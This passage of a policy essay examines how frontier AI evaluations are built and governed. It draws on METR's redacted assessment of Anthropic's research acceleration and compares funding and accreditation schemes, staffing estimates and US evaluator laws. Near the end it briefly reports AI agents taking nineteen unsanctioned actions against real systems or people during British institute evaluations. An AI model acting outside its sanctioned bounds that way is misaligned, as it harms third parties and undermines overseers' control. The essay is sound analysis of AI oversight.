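These objections can be examined in a real case. In the second half of 2026, METR worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

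Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

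The first step of the memo's procedure leaves only Anthropic and the outsiders it gives access to, such as METR, because nobody can build this evaluation without Anthropic's internal data. METR is clearly more independent than Anthropic. The remaining question is whether a public body could tell if METR's evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take.

The assessment's main measurement uses an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic adapted from one built by Epoch, so the company developed part of the instrument. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. A government could repeat some of this with public models, but it might get the wrong answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential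 RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump with no other change of pace, and that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The evidence on what caused the faster growth is even harder to check from outside, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks. A public body with only the published report probably couldn't detect a mistake in that evidence until much later, when the information would be of little use.

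The same public body could check most of the reasoning quickly if it had the full report. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish redacted reports on their own evaluations and to give governments more complete ones. Applying the same rule to embedded assessments would let Anthropic keep its secrets from competitors without making METR the only outsider who has seen the evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but he wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

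The assessment also supports some of Bak-Coleman's concerns. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR could still correctly answer no to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the offer anyway and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, so its practice was better than the standard. METR also acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic thereby decided which question METR could ask, which is part of developing the evaluation, but it wasn't hiding an unfavorable finding by METR, because METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this.

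METR still disagreed with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only someone with access to the private version could have compared it with the public statement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

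METR's willingness to publish this is evidence of its independence, but it is only one case, and it isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Faster progress brings stricter safety obligations closer, but it may also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A test that could only embarrass the company would provide better evidence about METR's independence.

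### What each remedy would change

Several proposals aim to make evaluators less dependent on companies. In one, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government institute act as a broker, negotiating access to models on behalf of third parties. Evaluators would then have less reason to worry about whether a company would invite them back, and the government would see the contracts and could ask whether they covered the right risks. But a broker with no legal power can only ask for access, and their memo does not settle who would pay.

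Kalkar and colleagues focus on money and want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund in advance. An administrator that neither companies nor evaluators help govern would assign and pay the evaluators. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose a friendlier evaluator. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work and wouldn't earn more for finding more failures. This is close to the Gujarat package, except that evaluators would be assigned by competitive selection or rotation instead of at random. The fund would also set money aside for other evaluators to repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block this.

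The part of the fund most relevant to developing evaluations would go to grants for new methods that anyone could use. If such a fund had paid for FrontierMath, OpenAI would have contributed to the cost without owning the problems or deciding when Epoch could name its funder.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and collect an opt-in fee from industry. Making the fee optional gives companies less reason to fight the plan, so it is easier to start. But a company expecting a bad result can stay out, unless customers, insurers or the government reward it for joining.

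| Source of influence | Government brokering | Mandatory pooled fund | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the evaluator | Reduced if the broker also helps choose | Removed | Removed for companies that join |
| The company pays the evaluator | Reduced only if the broker finds other money | Removed | Removed for companies that join |
| The company controls future access | Reduced | Reduced, with an outside body to settle disputes | Reduced if access comes with the assignment |
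| Evaluators hope for jobs or have friends at the company | Unchanged | Reduced by disclosure and recusal rules | Reduced if accreditation covers it |
| Donors hold stakes in AI companies | Unchanged | Reduced if the fund replaces donations | Reduced if fees replace donations |

The company would still hold the data under all three. A fund administrator could have sent an evaluator other than METR to Anthropic, but that evaluator would also have needed Anthropic's records and staff to find out how fast its research was moving. Access rules can force a company to hand over what an evaluator requests, but they help much less when the evaluator doesn't know what to request. The small number of experts would also remain a problem for years. An administrator who assigns evaluators at random from a list of five will often pick someone who used to work with the people being evaluated.

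The remedies also give governments more influence, and governments have their own interests. A government may want its country's AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, may be a large customer of the company under evaluation, or may want to avoid a finding that makes its policy look careless. An evaluator that relies on a government broker for access has a reason to please the broker. The Federation of American Scientists expects partisan influence over American agencies to grow after recent Supreme Court decisions, which is one reason it favors having government oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing itself. Kalkar and colleagues say the body that decides who qualifies as an evaluator doesn't have to be part of government, and that it may be wise to protect it from political shifts and funding restrictions. But their fund depends on a law to compel payment, and the legislature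 could later change the fund's rules or cut its fees.

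## Finding the staff, access and money

Rules that protect an evaluator's independence are of little use if nobody qualified can do the work. The first step of the memo's procedure is to determine who could build a test. Thurnherr and colleagues do this by listing what the test requires, but they don't estimate how many experts or how much access or money any candidate has.

### How many people a government would need

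Stein and colleagues roughly estimated how many staff a public body would need to audit advanced AI in a country like the United States. For each industry in their comparison, they counted the regulator's auditing staff and divided by the industry's revenue. They multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the size of the American advanced AI industry in 2024.

For aviation, they attributed 1,822 Federal Aviation Administration staff to auditing and put the industry's revenue at $63 billion. That gives 28.92 staff per billion dollars, or 723 people for a $25 billion AI industry, which they published as a range of 600 to 900. The table applies their ratios to industry revenues of $25 billion and $100 billion.

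| Industry | Auditing staff | Revenue | Staff per $1 billion | AI at $25 billion | AI at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.67 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.58 | 340 | 1,358 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.54 | 164 | 654 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.19 | 5 | 19 |

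Stein and colleagues conclude that evaluating AI would take hundreds of staff because they expect it to resemble the industries that are among those needing the most. If it resembled securities ratings, five people would be enough.

The method also assumes that the number of auditors needed grows in proportion to the industry's revenue. But revenue can quadruple because more customers pay for the same few models, and that wouldn't give auditors four times as many models to check. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry doesn't necessarily track the demand for audits.

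Some of the inputs are guesses, too. The count of aviation auditors assumes that the agency's staff are split equally among the tasks in its workforce plan. In the nuclear row, 36 staff and $0.36 billion would actually give 100 people per billion dollars, which would raise the estimate for AI from 1,667 to 2,500.

As a check, they asked 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many staff it would take to test a single model. For the following one to three years, the respondents estimated that each of four kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people one month if AI proved highly critical. The four kinds were expert attacks on the model, elicitation of dangerous capabilities, experiments with human users, and studies of the model's wider effects. Together they would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, so a government testing ten models a year would need about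 33 to 333 full-time staff. This estimate is a better guide to the work because it depends on the number of models instead of revenue, but its upper end is still ten times its lower end.

Both estimates count the people who run tests and judge the results, but exclude the people who develop the tests, who matter most for the memo's purposes. Development could take fewer people, since one set of questions can serve many models. It could also take more, if somebody has to redo the elicitation for every release. Active Site's uplift trial took four people more than a year.

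No government institute is likely to have nearly as many staff as the aviation pattern implies. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. According to ABC News, the institute's American counterpart is tiny.

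The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts testing one chatbot for one threat. They tried to get it to explain how to make anthrax, first by asking in different ways and then with a custom algorithm.

Many of these specialists come from the companies whose models they test. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute probably couldn't do the work without this kind of experience. But it also means that the memo's first arrangement, in which an institute develops evaluations alone, doesn't remove the personal ties that critics object to in third-party evaluators.

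One way to find more staff is to use research centers that already work for the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for Executive Order 14409, under which American security agencies are building a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The proposal would bring in federally funded centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. They have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. This resembles the memo's joint arrangement, but the centers would depend on the agencies whose benchmark they were checking.

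### Who controls what a test runs on

Staff also need access to models. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes have more direct access to information than others because leading AI companies operate in their jurisdictions. But according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

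The memo suggests that such well-placed institutes could build the most demanding tests and share them with other countries. In her own analysis, Thurnherr sees little risk in sharing evaluation software and standards. Detailed elicitation methods need more care, because someone could use leaked methods to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. She would not share access to unreleased models by default. A country that relied on its partners would therefore get evaluation tools more easily than access to unreleased models.

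Adan and colleagues, who include Trager, studied what partners get in practice. They distinguish *design authority* (control over what a test covers and how) from *infrastructure authority* (control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on). Design authority has two levels. An institute can write tasks within someone else's framework, or it can set the framework, including the categories of harm, the metrics and the scoring.

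They recorded what each of the ten members of the international network of institutes did in its three published joint tests, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's role in design grew from annotating model responses in Kiswahili and writing the analysis for that language in February to also building ten new tasks and the tools for them in July. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform. Three other institutes contributed substantially to the design in July without leading, and all three ran models themselves.

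Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs, so this may not be a case of rich countries keeping control from a poorer one. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents can't show whether either country chose its role or had no alternative. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that no work was done.

Their study of twelve African evaluation projects shows more clearly why the distinction matters. The research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, but ran it on commercial models with free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could have withdrawn those credits, and it employed several of Uhura's co-authors. Sunbird AI in Uganda designed its own speech-recognition study and ran it using about 20 hours of computing time, paid for with a foundation grant. Adan and colleagues rate Uhura's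 independence as partial and Sunbird's as high. They rate no project with only design authority higher than partial.

That pattern is less striking than it sounds, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. They acknowledge that this builds part of the result into the definitions. They also count a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, although the evaluator may be unable to continue when it ends.

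Giving an organization the job of developing a test doesn't make it independent. Thurnherr and colleagues treat independence mainly as the absence of a conflict of interest. Kenya's institute had no obvious conflict, but it also had no documented way to rerun its own tasks, try a different scoring method or test the next version of the model. A third party that writes questions for an AI company to run on its own servers is in a similar position. A government that funds such a group for its independence should also pay for computing power, negotiate direct access to the models and give the group the right to keep using the test.

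Money for hardware won't always be enough. Researchers in Barcelona trained an AI model for fetal ultrasound on one ordinary graphics card and tested it on scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals collected the scans but had no documented part in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the obstacle there was a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

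### Paying for a market of evaluators

Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to help more organizations become capable of building tests. They expect competition to improve quality, and they worry that an institute could lose its budget and leave nobody to take over. Besides acting as a broker between companies and evaluators, they suggest that governments could:

- publish free software for building and running tests, as Britain did with its Inspect platform;
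- support research interfaces that give outsiders deeper access to models without exposing company secrets;
- give academics grants and computing power;
- set standards for documenting tests, and publish guidance on which tests are most needed;
- clarify evaluators' legal liability, or take it on for a while;
- accredit evaluators;
- require companies to report on the tests they develop, and perhaps to register internal safety tests in advance.

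Some of these could backfire. If the guidance is too specific, evaluators may stop looking for risks it doesn't mention. Discussions about standards may exclude newcomers if only established organizations take part.

The January 2025 memo suggests that for the next two to four years, governments could pay some of evaluators' cost of entering the field, through quick grants or by assuming liability. That period would end between January 2027 and January 2029. Once enough capable evaluators exist, governments could concentrate on overseeing the main ones.

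American legislators have mostly started with the oversight. The table below draws on Kalkar and colleagues' review of laws and bills, as of October 2026. IVO stands for independent verification organization, a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems.

| Law or bill | Status | Main effect | Does it concern building tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | The state can designate IVOs; no company has to use one | Indirectly: applicants must show documented methods |
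| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Pilot in which up to five IVOs assess AI systems | Indirectly: the state sets the risk standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier companies need yearly outside audits from 2028 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | No |
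| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | IVOs can get a voluntary license and choose which risks to assess | Partly: an IVO with obsolete methods can lose its license |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, as introduced in July 2026 | Licensed IVOs assess very large frontier companies twice a year | Yes: the US institute would develop evaluation frameworks and standards |

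The Illinois law does the most to create a market for audits because it requires companies to obtain them. California's designation scheme could help customers and regulators identify suitable auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to hire them. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of the five state laws pays for building tests. Auditors will need tests by 2028, and if nobody has funded new ones, they may have to conduct their independent audits with tests the companies built.

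Accreditation doesn't solve this because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, an evaluator can correctly apply a method that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. In forensic science, separate reviews examine whether a technique itself has scientific support. Kalkar and colleagues want research bodies to run similar studies of AI tests, and note that the institutions to certify AI evaluators don't exist yet either. California's requirement for documented methods should make such studies easier, but documentation alone won't show that a test works.

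The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This goes further than the memo's suggestion, because an injured person can still get compensation when a government takes on an evaluator's liability, but may get nothing if the evaluator is immune. Evaluations can cause harm because AI agents sometimes act outside the test. The middle-power survey reports that the British institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

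Connecticut instead gives companies that pass verification some evidentiary support in civil cases. This gives them a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for a lenient verifier.

### Who tests outside the United States

The middle-power survey covers twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no frontier AI company but matter as markets or rule-makers. It found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the companies that build the models to evaluate them.

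These counts give a voluntary guide the same weight as an EU regulation, so they don't measure how much testing each party does. But they show that governments have rarely asked for evaluators to be independent. When governments have asked, they have often borrowed the practice from other fields. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank expects financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

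Most of the provisions name a kind of test but don't specify a benchmark or what counts as failing. So a company that assesses itself often gets to both build the test and set the pass mark, which is what worries Thurnherr and colleagues most.

The proposal for mandatory reporting has not been widely adopted in these jurisdictions either. Fewer than a quarter of the survey's provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. Governments have been more willing to set up institutes, but of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given its body the power to act on its findings.

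### Everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues object that the American market is forming around the wrong customers. Most of the laws and bills that specify a risk focus on catastrophes, and most concern the model itself. A draft bill that Anthropic floated would have the government act only on an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An AI system that wrongly rejects job applicants or cuts off benefits would not meet that threshold.

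Harms like these depend on how an organization uses a model. The same model might help one employer draft emails and another screen applicants, and Kalkar and colleagues think only the second may need an independent evaluation. To build a suitable test, an evaluator needs to know who the applicants are, what the staff do with the model's recommendations and what people have complained about. If anyone has collected that information, the employer has it, and the company that built the model usually doesn't.

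The employer doesn't clearly fit into any of the memo's four arrangements. It isn't a government institute or an AI company, and it isn't a third party because it has its own reasons to want a good result. It also doesn't always have what an evaluator needs. When Michigan's state auditor examined the algorithm used by the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside supplier for the data and couldn't provide complete figures on time.

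Public money should arguably go to catastrophic risks first. An employer has some reason to test a screening tool it buys, while no customer has much reason to pay for a test of whether a model helps terrorists. But rejected applicants, who bear much of the harm from a biased tool, aren't the ones buying it. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organizations that could gain from a wider market, but their objection is still sound, and it matters most for deciding who builds the tests. Specialists in pathogens and cyberattacks can't easily switch to hiring or welfare, so if only those specialists are trained, few people will be able to develop other tests.
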